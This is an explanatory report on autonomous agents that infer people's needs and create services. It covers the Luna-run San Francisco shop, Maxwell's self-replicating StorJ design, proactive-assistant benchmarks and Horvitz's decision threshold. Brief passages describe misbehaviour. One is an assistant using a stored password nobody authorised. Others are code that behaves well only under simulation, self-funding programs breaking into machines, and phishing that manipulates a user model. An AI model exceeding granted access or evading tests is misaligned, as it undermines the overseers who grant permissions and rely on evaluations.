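# Networked machines that find human needs and create services to meet them

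## The idea and its origins

The machines described in this report are software that runs on a network, identifies what people need, and builds and delivers services to meet those needs without a person directing it. The idea draws on research into how people and computers share work, early writing about digital currency, and recent work on building programs around language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Writers have called versions of it an "autonomous agent", a "decentralised autonomous corporation" and a "self-sovereign agent", among other names, and have not always meant the same thing.

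Since April 2026 a shop in San Francisco has come fairly close to the full idea. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI programs behave in real settings, signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in an account and gave a payment card to a program called Luna. Luna's one directive, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, was to turn the money into a profitable business. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the shop Andon Market, designed the logo and the interior, chose a stock of books, candles, games and art prints, advertised for staff and interviewed them. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call in a new employee at the last minute. People did some of the work. Besides signing the lease, Andon Labs helped with permits and formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique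 in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

Most of the subject's vocabulary applies to this case. Luna is an *agent*, a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, today usually built on a language model. A language model alone only produces text. Luna can order candles because of its *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a schedule. The harness connects Luna to the shop's banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, pricing and staff rota, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment. Andon Labs is the *operator*, the person or company that sets an agent running and supplies its accounts and money. The *users* are the people whose need the service should meet, here shoppers who may never have heard of the operator. A *service* is a tool, product or continuing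 activity, digital or physical, that others can use, such as a shop or a phone app.

Luna's directive was a *mandate*, a broad standing instruction such as "run this shop at a profit". Unlike a request for a particular task, such as "order forty candles", a mandate leaves the agent to work out what tasks to do. Andon Labs intended Luna to have this freedom. Its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, left Luna to "do whatever it wanted with" the space.

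### The five steps

A *need* is something a person would be better off having, whether or not they have asked for it or know of it. Getting from a need to a working service takes five steps:

1. Observe people: take in information about what they do, say or lack.
2. Infer a need: conclude from that information that they would be better off with something.
3. Decide to act: settle, without a request, that the need is worth meeting.
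4. Create the service: make something usable that did not exist before.
5. Keep it running: operate it, repair it and cover its costs.

A machine counts as doing a step only if it makes the choice the step calls for, rather than carrying out one that a designer or operator has already made. This standard is strict, and Luna does not fully meet it. Andon Labs had decided on a physical shop before Luna did anything, so Luna could work out what people on that street might buy but had no occasion to find out what they lacked.

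A simpler machine, such as a thermostat, acts all day without a request, but it does only a small part of the work of keeping the heating running. It measures the air rather than people's needs, the householder has chosen the temperature, and the boiler was already there.

A shopping recommender does much better at the start. It records what each customer looks at and buys, compares that with other customers' records, predicts another purchase and suggests it without being asked. This involves observation and some inference, although what a person will buy may not leave them better off. The recommender cannot create anything, so if a thousand customers search for a left-handed tin opener that the shop does not stock, it will keep showing them right-handed ones.

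A coding agent can create a service, but a person still has to find the need for it. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes entrepreneurs telling agents aloud what to build. People who cannot write code produce working software this way. Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, who had built two automated biology laboratories, instructed an agent to complete another. The agent is coordinating a budget of roughly $500,000, buying the instruments and instructing the contractors. Even on a project of this size, it was Reiter and Busch who saw the use for a laboratory and decided to have one.

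### StorJ

The bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell worked out a much more independent machine well before language models could do any of this. His essay *StorJ*, dated 6 December 2011, describes a file-storage program of the same name that earns the money it needs to keep running. The design depends on bitcoin because a program can hold and spend it without a bank account.

A customer sends enough bitcoin to cover 24 hours of hosting and one download, then uploads a file. Each day of storage and each byte transferred reduces the customer's balance. When the balance falls below zero, StorJ refuses downloads, and if it stays there too long, StorJ deletes the file. Anyone can pay to keep a file online, not only the uploader. StorJ uses its income to rent the server it runs on from hosting companies that accept bitcoin and let programs place orders through an API.

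A StorJ program with money to spare starts a copy of itself on another company's servers. Each copy sets prices according to its own costs, so a copy on cheap servers can undercut the others. A copy that earns enough can start more copies. Copies also barter with each other for backup storage.

Maxwell acknowledged that a program in 2011 could not work out by itself how to install and maintain a copy of itself with an unfamiliar host. StorJ therefore buys the knowledge from people. It advertises for a script that will load it onto a new host, and people submit offers. StorJ cannot tell a good offer from a fraudulent one, so the terms have to make fraud unprofitable. Whoever makes an offer puts up more than the full cost of the new copy. StorJ spends the minimum needed to start the copy, runs tests on it, and begins to send it customers, at first relaying their traffic to monitor how the copy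 behaves. The copy pays its parent a share of the profits. If the payments stop or customers complain, the parent shuts the copy down and keeps the funds. If the copy proves reliable, the parent repays the investor with interest and gives the copy control of itself. An honest investor gets a return, along with customers that a new storage business would have struggled to find.

StorJ works around its other limits in a similar way. It pays people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to design its web pages, then shows different versions to different visitors and measures which works better. This lets it choose a design without a model of what makes a page attractive. It may also accept new application code after testing it in simulation. Maxwell conceded that malicious code might detect the simulation and behave well until released. He argued that one bad copy would do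 a parent little harm, and that the parent can be more cautious about sending customers to altered copies than to exact ones.

Nearly all of this machinery serves the last of the five steps. StorJ keeps itself running, even moving its data and money elsewhere when a host changes its API. It also decides when and where to copy itself. People write the original program and every improvement, which StorJ then tests and multiplies. It observes people through their payments, complaints and reactions to page designs. These could show that one version of StorJ does better than another, but not that its customers would rather have a translation service. Maxwell himself decided that StorJ should sell storage, because simple file storage is "always in demand".

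Maxwell relied on evolution to improve StorJ. Copies that nobody pays for run out of money and disappear, while altered copies that people like multiply. After enough alterations, a copy might meet a need that Maxwell never thought of, without having inferred it. But the alterations come from people who write code and offer it to the program, so a person would still have noticed the need first.

Maxwell published a description, not a working program. The company Storj later took its name from his idea, according to Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network*. Storj sells encrypted storage, but it is led by people.

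### Before and after StorJ

The idea of programs that pay for their own computing is older than bitcoin. In *autonomous agents* (12 January 1998), a message to a mailing list on cryptography and privacy, Adam Back proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space. Anyone could release a program into it as long as the program paid for what it used. The programs could send their profits to their creators or use them to "self propagate". Back named no currency for this market. He asked whether anyone would let such a program run on their own system, since one with enough money could fund its own break-ins to a series of machines and send back the documents it found.

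According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz connected the idea with bitcoin in 2011, and Maxwell took it up in the same discussion. The wiki defines an agent more narrowly than is usual today, as a program that survives by selling services for bitcoin and renting servers with the proceeds. It differs from other software in dealing with people as "a peer rather than a tool". Much of the page concerns fraud. Such programs are poor judges of character, and the wiki assumes that they cannot go to court, so it proposes arrangements that need little trust. An agent would pay for its server by the minute. It would run purchased code in a sealed environment, away from its money, until long-standing customers had reviewed the code. A new copy would generate its secret key inside a protected part of the processor, where the server's owner could not read it, and prove this to its parent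 before the parent sent any funds. Maxwell was more hopeful about the law. He thought that customers and investors, as injured parties, could bring a case that protected the program, and that a StorJ program might even order its own incorporation through web forms.

Such programs had become a fashionable subject by January 2014, when the blog post *Mike Hearn discusses autonomous agents at Turing Festival 2013* appeared. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had written three articles on them, and the programmer Mike Hearn had extended the idea to hardware in his 2013 talk. Hearn's best-known example is a driverless taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* he explains that designers could program it to take only a small profit, which would keep fares low. As with StorJ, the designer picks the need and the machine meets it, in this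 case by providing a cheap ride.

Other researchers had started from people's needs rather than from money. In the 1990s they built interface agents, programs that monitored how someone used software such as email and offered to take over repetitive tasks. In the early 2000s, researchers in proactive computing aimed to have networked sensors and processors anticipate what people would want. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) reviewed related work on software that shares the initiative with its user or responds to the user's surroundings, and found that most of it kept users in the foreground and agents in the background. They proposed a more flexible relationship, in which people lead at some times and software at others. In their disaster-relief example, drones survey an area without disturbing the rescuers but may interrupt them with important findings,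 and either a person or a program may propose the plan. A more everyday example from the same research programme, ORCHID, is a smart meter that monitors a home's energy use and recommends changes of routine to cut the bill.

These systems observe people and anticipate some of their needs, which StorJ could not do, but they rely on services that already exist. The rescuers' plan uses drones and maps that are already available, and the smart meter only gives advice. Neither Jennings's collectives nor the bitcoin programs had a general way to turn an observed need into a new service, though research on automatically combining existing web services made some progress towards this.

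### What language models added

Language models supplied much of what Maxwell's program had to buy. Inside a suitable harness they can browse the web, write and run code, and call on outside software services, abilities that *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) takes as the starting point for asking whether agents could come to pay for their own operation. A small incident shows the difference from 2011. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian engineer, had built a personal assistant that could not process voice messages. When it received an audio file, it found a conversion program on the computer, found a stored password for an online transcription service, transcribed the message and replied. The story comes from an opinion column, Mint's *Moltbook and the day the AI agents started a club*, and it is one anecdote about a small task. Still, StorJ would have had to advertise for a script. (Nobody had told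 the assistant to use that password, either.)

Language models also let programs learn more about people. An agent with a language model can read the complaints that StorJ could only count, and suggest how to fix the problems. It can also communicate with people in ordinary language. One of Luna's employees answered an advertisement on the job site Indeed, and the agent interviewed him over Zoom.

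The larger change is probably generality. Maxwell had to choose storage in advance because StorJ's code was written to store files. An agent that can write new programs isn't limited to one service, so in principle the machine, rather than its designer, can choose which need to meet. Financially, however, Luna is less independent than StorJ was designed to be. It spends its operator's money through its operator's accounts, and Andon Labs steps in when necessary.

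### Three questions to keep apart

People often treat evidence on one of three separate questions as if it settled another: whether a machine can do each of the five steps, whether any machine does all five, and whether one should. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers". His agents hire staff and manage supplies, which is good evidence about creating and running a service but little evidence about finding a need, because the lab had picked the line of business.

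An agent can also be good at each step and still often fail at the whole task. If it got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real errors are not independent, and early ones do the most damage. If the agent infers the wrong need at the start, it may build the service carefully and run it reliably, but nobody will need it.

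*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 position paper on personal agents, addresses fairly directly whether any machine does all five. It lists "proactive service", meaning action on inferred intent without an explicit request, as a capability that such agents ought to have. It reports that the few current products it describes, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, now continue working between conversations, but that users still set the goals, define the agent's authority and decide when consequential actions may go ahead. A possible counterexample is a company that the investor Helena Gagern described to The Irish Times. She said it had a drug in animal testing and no employees, and that agents drove everything, including the choice of disease. If that is accurate, agents made a choice about need that people normally make. But the account is second-hand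 and doesn't name the company, and the founder had already decided to rebuild his former employer's business with AI.

Whether a machine should do all this depends partly on what people want to keep for themselves. *Synergy* (2026), a paper on agents for the open web, argues that a proactive system is useful because it acts before anyone has fully directed it, but that this can also leave the user feeling displaced. In 2014, Jennings and colleagues had already asked when users need to be in control and when software should override them, which can't be settled by measuring how capable the software is.

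Some measures of agents treat supervision purely as a burden. Wu and colleagues propose to score an agent as U − λP, where U is the value it delivers after its running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1, P is the burden of supervising it, and λ is the weight given to that burden. If U is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, an agent with a burden of 0.4 scores 0.4, and one that nobody supervises scores 0.6. This is a sensible score for a user tired of approving every step. Wu and colleagues insist that users keep the power to revise goals and withdraw delegation at every level of autonomy, but using that power raises an agent's score only when it leads to a better result.

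## What it means for a machine to identify a need

The first two of the five steps, observing people and inferring a need, require a machine to work out what would leave someone better off. A machine can more easily find out what the person asks for, prefers, or is trying to do at that moment, or what people in general will buy, and it can mistake any of these for a need.

Suppose a woman's kitchen light keeps flickering and she tells an assistant on her phone to order a new bulb. The bulb is her request. Her preference is for warm light over white. Her immediate goal is to see well enough to finish cooking. Thousands of people in her city buy bulbs every week, so there is market demand for them. But the light flickers because the wiring is faulty, so she needs an electrician.

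An assistant could deliver the right bulb within the hour and still leave her with wiring that might start a fire. She doesn't know about the wiring, so she would probably be pleased with the service. Market demand would not reveal the problem either, because it measures what people will pay for. Someone who can't afford an electrician needs one as much as anyone else but adds nothing to the demand for electricians.

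*HALO* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026), a test of assistants that act unasked, sorts needs into four types. A dependency is a missing prerequisite for something the person plans to do. A blockage stops something already under way. A risk is a bad outcome that has not happened yet, such as an electrical fire. An opportunity is a benefit the person could miss without losing anything. Opportunities are the hardest to tell from a sales pitch, because almost anything sold would benefit somebody a little.

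### Hard cases

A man watches short videos on his phone from eleven at night until three in the morning. A system that equates what he chooses with what he needs will identify a need for more videos. He may well need sleep, or he may be sitting up with a sick child and using the videos to stay awake, and the viewing record would look much the same in either case.

Experimental evidence suggests that people scroll more than they would have chosen to in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, so a machine that treated all scrolling as a failure of self-control would be wrong about most of it.

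People who know the facts can also disagree about what would leave someone better off. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) warn that an assistant with an accurate picture of a doctoral student might help the student cancel meetings with advisors to make time for ice cream. They admit, half in jest, that they could not agree whether this would be bad. The first author, a doctoral student, suspected that the student's real self would enjoy procrastinating.

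When a deadline passes without anyone noticing, a machine has no behaviour to interpret. The evidence might be an email that promised a report by the third of the month, a calendar entry, and the absence of a report. A machine that only monitors what the user is doing now will miss the lapse. A machine that finds it still has to work out whether anyone needs the report, because the client may have dropped the project.

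There are also products that many people would buy and regret. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied something close to this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). College students wanted payment to give up TikTok on their own, which by the usual measure shows that they valued it. But many would have preferred that nobody around them used it, themselves included. A shopkeeping agent that judged products by sales would rate such a product a success. These students needed everyone to leave together, which no individual purchase could achieve.

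Regret is an imperfect guide too. A traveller who buys insurance and has an uneventful trip may feel the money was wasted, but was still better off insured. A fairer test is whether the buyer would make the same choice again with the same information.

### How current systems infer needs

Most systems that try to anticipate needs collect information about the user, build a model of the user from it, propose things the user might need, and rank the proposals.

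Shaikh and colleagues' program captures the user's computer screen whenever they type or click, and a model that can read images turns each capture into a written description. The program can also take in notifications and files. Yang, Xu and colleagues' *ProAgent* (2025) uses smart glasses and a phone to observe the user outdoors. Running the camera all the time would drain the glasses' battery, so the phone monitors movement and location, which uses little power. The camera takes a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the user is moving or near somewhere like a shop or a bus stop.

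Some systems try to infer needs from hesitation. In *Proactive VA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) observed ten postgraduates who described their thoughts aloud while using a complicated data-analysis tool. The students paused for two or three seconds on average between actions, and a run of longer pauses often meant that a student was stuck. The researchers needed the students' own words to establish why. By matching the logs with the recordings, they identified 105 problems. In 53 of them the student did not understand the data, in 23 the tool was unfamiliar, and in 29 the student had missed or mistaken something in the task.

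People can imply a need in conversation without stating it. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 198 dialogues containing such needs. The models had particular difficulty offering something useful after finishing the task the user set, and their scores on six standard benchmarks poorly predicted how well they did this.

The next stage is to turn these observations into a model of the user. In Shaikh and colleagues' program, this is a list of plain statements, each with a confidence score. After the user opens a wedding invitation, the program might record with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with 0.4 confidence that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. When a new statement arrives, the program retrieves related ones and revises them. In one example, it recorded that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that the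 user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It merged these into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user and gave it 10 out of 10, a high score for a statement based on two observations.

A user model also has to keep track of tasks that are still pending. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions is about the same slides, but it does not mean the agent should send them. Their system therefore stores the goal separately from the condition for acting on it.

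Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, proposes needs by gathering the statements related to each new statement about the user and having a language model write five suggestions. If the statements mention a wedding in Chicago, a lack of formal clothes and a tight budget, Gumbo might suggest a search for cheap suit rentals. The danger is that an assistant will propose whatever it can do, whether or not the user needs it. Bei and colleagues guard against this with a rule that an available action is not evidence that the user has the corresponding goal, so an assistant should not infer that its user is hungry from its own ability to book restaurants.

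Gumbo then decides which suggestions are worth showing. Let P be the probability that the user would find a suggestion useful, B the benefit if so, F the cost of interrupting with a useless suggestion, and M the cost of withholding a useful one. Showing the suggestion has an expected value of P·B − (1 − P)·F, and withholding it has an expected value of −P·M. Gumbo shows the suggestion when the first figure is higher, which is the case when

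P > F / (B + F + M).

If B is 6, F is 4 and M is 2, Gumbo needs to be more than one-third sure. The weak point is that the same language model that writes the suggestions also estimates their probability, benefit and costs. In practice, too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers added a limit of one a minute.

### Who decides what counts as a need

Any test of these systems requires an answer key, and what people choose to put in it affects what the scores mean.

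*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) describes PROBE, a test whose answers were set in advance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated 1,000 office situations based on 235 professional profiles. Each situation contained one hidden problem, such as an overdue piece of work, and came with about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, most of them irrelevant. The model under test had to search for the relevant documents, identify the problem, and resolve it by choosing the one correct action from about 25 and filling in the details.

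GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score on resolving problems, 0.40 out of 1, and scored 0.42 and 0.43 on identifying them. When the leading models failed to identify a problem, they had usually got its root cause wrong. Once they had identified a problem, they chose the wrong action only about 10% of the time, though they often left out details or got them wrong. Finding the need was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science averaged 0.71 on identification, but they worked from a version of the task about one-hundredth as long. Their result shows that people can make sense of the problems, but it doesn't show that they would beat the models on the full task.

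Models have improved a good deal since then. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months at a company and tested 17 models on 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Scores for finding and completing the tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, missed half the tasks, while the strongest models lost most of their marks in carrying tasks out. But a model gets credit for finding a task by citing the record that contains the request, such as a colleague's email asking for a quarterly report. This is useful work for an assistant, but it is closer to finding requests than finding needs, because somebody has already put the need into words.

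Another approach is to count a need as real if people would accept the help. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) recorded people using computers for coding, writing and everyday tasks. After each event, a model could propose a task or make no proposal. Three annotators judged sample proposals, and the researchers trained another model to imitate their judgments. That second model graded the main test of 233 real events.

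The best system scored 66.47% on F1, the harmonic mean of recall (here, roughly, the share of needs the system caught) and precision (the share of its offers that the grader accepted). Its recall was 100% and its precision 49.78%, so it missed no needs, but the grader rejected about half of its offers. An assistant can get this result by offering help nearly all the time. The method also favours needs that models can already propose, because annotators registered a need by accepting a proposal that a model had written.

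Later scores on the same benchmark are higher and depend heavily on the harness. Bei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no memory of earlier events, and 0.74 with their memory system. With the memory system, 39% of its offers were still false alarms.

In HALO, Pei and colleagues used human judges throughout. Twenty annotators assessed 8,000 responses from ten models and were asked what was wrong with the help they rejected. The models could search a fictional person's messages, calendar and files before deciding whether to help. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable, including those where it rightly did nothing. Across all the models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. Proactivity-Gym, from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), tests timing as a separate skill. The models did about equally well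 on all four types of need, at 54% to 56%. However, the annotators were judging what would help a fictional person, not what would help in their own lives.

Using a model to play the user is cheaper, but the choice of model can greatly change the result. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users accepted 80% of the proposals from an assistant based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet when a small model, Qwen 3 4B, played the user, and 49.5% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the user. The assistant was the same in both cases, so the acceptance rate depends partly on the model playing the user.

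The remaining option is to ask the people concerned. Yang and colleagues had 20 volunteers record 92 hours of their daily lives, then watch the recordings and mark when they would have welcomed help and what kind. Their system, ProAgent, was up to 27.7% more accurate than competing systems at matching these periods. When the same volunteers rated its suggestions, 75% found the content useful and 85% said they would be willing to use it in daily life.

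Some volunteers had not marked a need for a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, but thought the reminder reasonable when they saw it. Yang and colleagues treat such cases as gaps in the annotation. The volunteers could also have had a need they did not know about, or they may have agreed just because the suggestion sounded sensible. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether the volunteers got up and whether they were later glad they had.

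Shaikh and colleagues also had eighteen participants each give the program 200 of their own emails and then check what it had inferred. The participants rated 76% of the statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. A version that could not look up or revise its earlier statements was almost as accurate, at 74%, but its confidence ratings were a poorer guide to which statements were likely to be wrong.

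A system can describe someone accurately without identifying what they need, and only the evaluation of Gumbo's suggestions tested that second step. Five people used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only observed, without making suggestions. They rated 25% of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant who was moving across the country, Gumbo worked back from the move-in date to a schedule that accounted for the budget and the roommate. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. The ratings are probably generous because all the participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance.

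### What constant observation costs

The moving plan was good because Gumbo had read the participant's conversations with the roommate. A system that infers needs from everyday life has to observe much of it, and most of what it observes will turn out to be irrelevant.

Shaikh and colleagues tried to protect users' privacy with a filter. Before the program stores anything, the filter checks whether the user would expect to share that kind of information. It would keep a work email but discard a bank password. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One was surprised to see friends' names. In the screen study, a participant objected that the program had stored inferences about sensitive subjects because the participant had discussed them with other people.

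People also get used to being watched. Two of the five Gumbo users sometimes forgot that it was running. One said they would never have installed it without knowing and trusting the researcher, but two wanted to keep it after the study and thought of more data to give it. More data makes the suggestions better, so the users who benefit most from such an assistant will tend to reveal the most.

These systems also collect information about people who have not agreed to it. The roommate and the friends in the emails did not sign up for the study, and passers-by do not choose to be recorded by someone's smart glasses. Yang and colleagues suggest warning bystanders with lights or sounds, and processing data on the user's own devices. With a warning light, bystanders can see that the glasses are recording, but they still have no way to refuse.

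A machine that identifies needs by observing people can also be manipulated. In one case, Shaikh and colleagues' program treated a phishing email as evidence of the user's interests and recorded that inference with fairly high confidence. A seller who understood the system could write emails to mislead it in the same way. The assistant might then recommend the seller's product even if the user had deleted the emails unread.

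### One person's need and a population's

PROBE, HALO and the other tests above concern one person at a time. A machine that creates services for the public has to find a need that many people share, which takes different evidence. It has only a little information about each person, whereas a personal assistant has a lot about one user and can check a guess with them. The machine has to estimate how many people have a problem, how serious it is for them and what they do about it now.

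A machine that looks for human needs may have no record of the people it most has to learn about. A shop can count the customers who search its website for a left-handed tin opener, but not the left-handed people who gave up looking years ago. Luna was guessing at a neighbourhood's unrecorded needs when it chose books and candles for its San Francisco shop.

Protecting privacy makes needs harder to identify. Shaikh and colleagues sensibly want each person's user model to stay on that person's own devices. But then no machine can detect that ten thousand people are stuck on the same tax form unless somebody pools at least a summary of their problems.

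Language models can do some of the work of market research. Artem Timoshenko, Chengfeng Mao and John Hauser tested this with a marketing consultancy in *Can Large Language Models Extract Customer Needs as well as Professional Analysts?* (2025). Professionals judged lists of needs drawn from customers' own words, without knowing whether analysts or a model had produced them. A model trained on earlier examples of analysts' work did as well as the analysts or better, but a general-purpose model given only written instructions was not accurate or specific enough.

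This is the most direct evidence that a machine can find needs in a population, but it covers only cases where customers have already described their experiences. Because reviews come from people who bought something, they are a good source of complaints about existing products, such as electric toothbrushes, but a poor source of ideas about products that don't exist yet. The professionals judged whether the needs were well expressed and supported by the text. Whether meeting those needs would make anyone better off would have to be assessed after someone built the product.

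### Does behaviour reveal need?

Many of these systems, and most shopping recommenders, rely on some version of the following argument:

1. People usually know what would leave them better off.
2. When they choose freely, they choose what they believe will leave them better off.
3. A detailed record of their behaviour shows what they chose and what they passed over.
4. Therefore, a machine with a detailed enough record can work out what would leave them better off, and so what they need.

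The argument resembles the economic theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, but it goes further. Samuelson inferred from people's choices how they rank their options. This inference does not require the ranking to be good for them.

The woman with the flickering light shows a problem with the first premise. She knows her kitchen better than any machine does, but she doesn't know its wiring. People are least likely to know about the needs that a proactive machine would be most useful for finding.

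The second premise fails for some of the man's scrolling if he would have set himself a limit that afternoon. It is also doubtful for the students on TikTok. Each may have chosen sensibly to be there because everyone else was, but their choices do not show that they would have preferred everyone to leave.

A record of behaviour rarely shows what the options were. If a shop sells only right-handed tin openers, a left-handed customer who buys one shows only that they preferred it to having none. Records are also ambiguous, as Zhao and colleagues found with their students' pauses. ProAgent made similar mistakes on the street, offering bus times at stops that the user rarely used or had no interest in, and comparing prices of cheap everyday items for someone who wanted comparisons only for expensive ones.

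Behaviour is good evidence of need when people understand their situation, have real alternatives and find out quickly whether they chose well. Someone who checks the same bus time every morning almost certainly needs it. When any of these conditions is missing, behaviour only gives a machine a reason to ask, or to make a small offer and learn from the reply. Yang and colleagues found that ProAgent's false alarms fell by 5.8% when it took account of users' spoken feedback.

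### Needs that sellers create

So far we have assumed that needs exist before a machine looks for them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith doubted that this was true of much of what people buy. In *The Affluent Society* (1958) he argued that in a rich country, producing goods also creates the wants they satisfy, indirectly when people see what their neighbours have, and directly through advertising. He called this the "dependence effect". Galbraith wrote that if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts each morning, we might praise whoever made him shirts, but we would be less impressed if making the shirts had summoned the demons. He concluded that satisfying such wants is a weak justification for producing more.

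Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that few wants beyond food, shelter and sex arise without outside influence, but denied that this makes the others unimportant. Nobody would want novels if no one had ever written any, but that does not mean literature has little value. He also distinguished between influencing a want and determining it. Each producer tries to shape people's tastes, but it competes with other producers and with everything else in a person's surroundings, and the customer still chooses.

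Hayek's first point, that a want can count even if a new service prompted it, seems right. Gumbo detected which video game character one user kept pausing on while watching streams, and suggested other streamers who played as that character. The user went on to watch them. The user had not wanted to watch those streamers beforehand, but that is no reason to dismiss the suggestion. A machine that creates services depends on Hayek's point, because counting only pre-existing wants would exclude nearly every new service.

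Hayek's second point is less reassuring when the seller is a personal agent, and it applies less the more that agent controls what a person sees. An agent that reads its user's messages and decides which offers to show has far more influence than an advertiser in 1961 who bought a magazine page and hoped people would read it. The agent may also face no competitor on the user's phone, and users may take its suggestions as advice from a helper.

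Galbraith's argument implies that when an agent profits from the needs it reports, its sales cannot show that it found a need, because its own promotion may have produced those sales. Suppose an agent sends people frequent news of local burglaries and then sells them alarms. Its records will show a growing need for alarms in a neighbourhood where burglary has not increased. The agent can produce this result without intending to, by trying many messages and repeating the ones that sell, as Maxwell's StorJ was to do with its web pages.

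Better evidence of a need would come from outside the agent's promotion: complaints that predate it, a comparison with similar people who never saw the offer, or customers' opinions some months after they bought. It would also help to know whether the agent ever reports a need that earns it nothing, since a seller has little reason to mention problems its product won't fix.

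## When a machine should act without being asked

The third of the five steps is deciding whether to act on a need, even one the machine has inferred correctly. A man may need more exercise without wanting an agent to book him a gym class, and a useful reminder about tomorrow's meeting can be a nuisance if it interrupts another meeting.

*Proactivity* means acting on an anticipated need without an explicit request. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes it from autonomy, the ability to work without supervision, because an agent can have either without the other. The agent equipping Reiter and Busch's biology laboratory is autonomous, since it buys instruments and instructs contractors by itself, but two people asked for the laboratory. An assistant that tells the user, unasked, that the chemist closes early today is proactive, even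 though it leaves everything else to the user.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls an intervention proactive only if the system itself chose something that its instructions had left open, such as the goal or the moment, and could have stayed silent instead. An alarm that goes off at eight speaks first, but it is not proactive because the user has already decided what it should do and when. Whether an action is proactive therefore depends on the instruction. Stocking candles was Luna's own initiative because its mandate to run a profitable business did not mention them, whereas an agent told to order forty candles shows no initiative by ordering them.

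### What prompts the work

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* distinguishes three triggers for unrequested work. The first is a request for something else, as when a coding agent fixing one error finds and repairs a separate defect nearby. The second is an outside event, such as a calendar alert for a meeting in ten minutes, which prompts the agent to look up the notes from the last meeting. The third is the agent's own review. For example, it might read a user's unfinished research paper overnight and find that an experiment is missing.

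The trigger limits which needs an agent can find. An agent that waits for events will miss a problem that produces none, such as a report that nobody has started. Regular reviews can catch these problems, but each review uses computing power even when the agent finds nothing. A machine that creates services for the public would have to rely heavily on its own reviews, because most of those people have never asked it for anything.

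### Horvitz's threshold

Much of the research on this decision goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz had built LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that did not. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

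Horvitz started from four possible outcomes: the need is real or it isn't, and the program acts or it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the need is real, and let u stand for the value of each outcome to the user. The expected values are

acting: p·u(act, need) + (1 − p)·u(act, no need)

not acting: p·u(wait, need) + (1 − p)·u(wait, no need).

Let G be the gain from a right action, u(act, need) − u(wait, need), and let C be the cost of a wrong one, u(wait, no need) − u(act, no need). Subtracting the second line from the first gives p·G − (1 − p)·C. The program should act when this is positive, which is the case when

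p > C / (C + G).

Suppose an agent reads an email suggesting that a conference has moved back a day, and considers changing its user's train ticket. A correct change would save her some trouble, a gain of 1, while a mistaken one would lose her a cheap fare, a loss of 3. The threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the agent should be more than 75% sure before it changes the ticket. If the railway lets her reverse the change free of charge, the only loss from a mistake is the bother of changing back, say 0.25, and the threshold falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

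If the agent is 60% sure, it should change the flexible ticket but not the expensive one. Over a hundred such cases, changing either kind of ticket would gain 60, but the mistakes would lose 120 on expensive tickets and only 10 on flexible ones. The lower threshold depends on the user noticing each mistake in time to reverse it.

Gumbo's rule for showing suggestions, described in the previous section, is the same except that it splits the gain into two parts. Horvitz co-authored the Gumbo work.

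The threshold can change with the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts. It can act with less certainty when the user is in a hurry, because missing a real need is then worse. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly.

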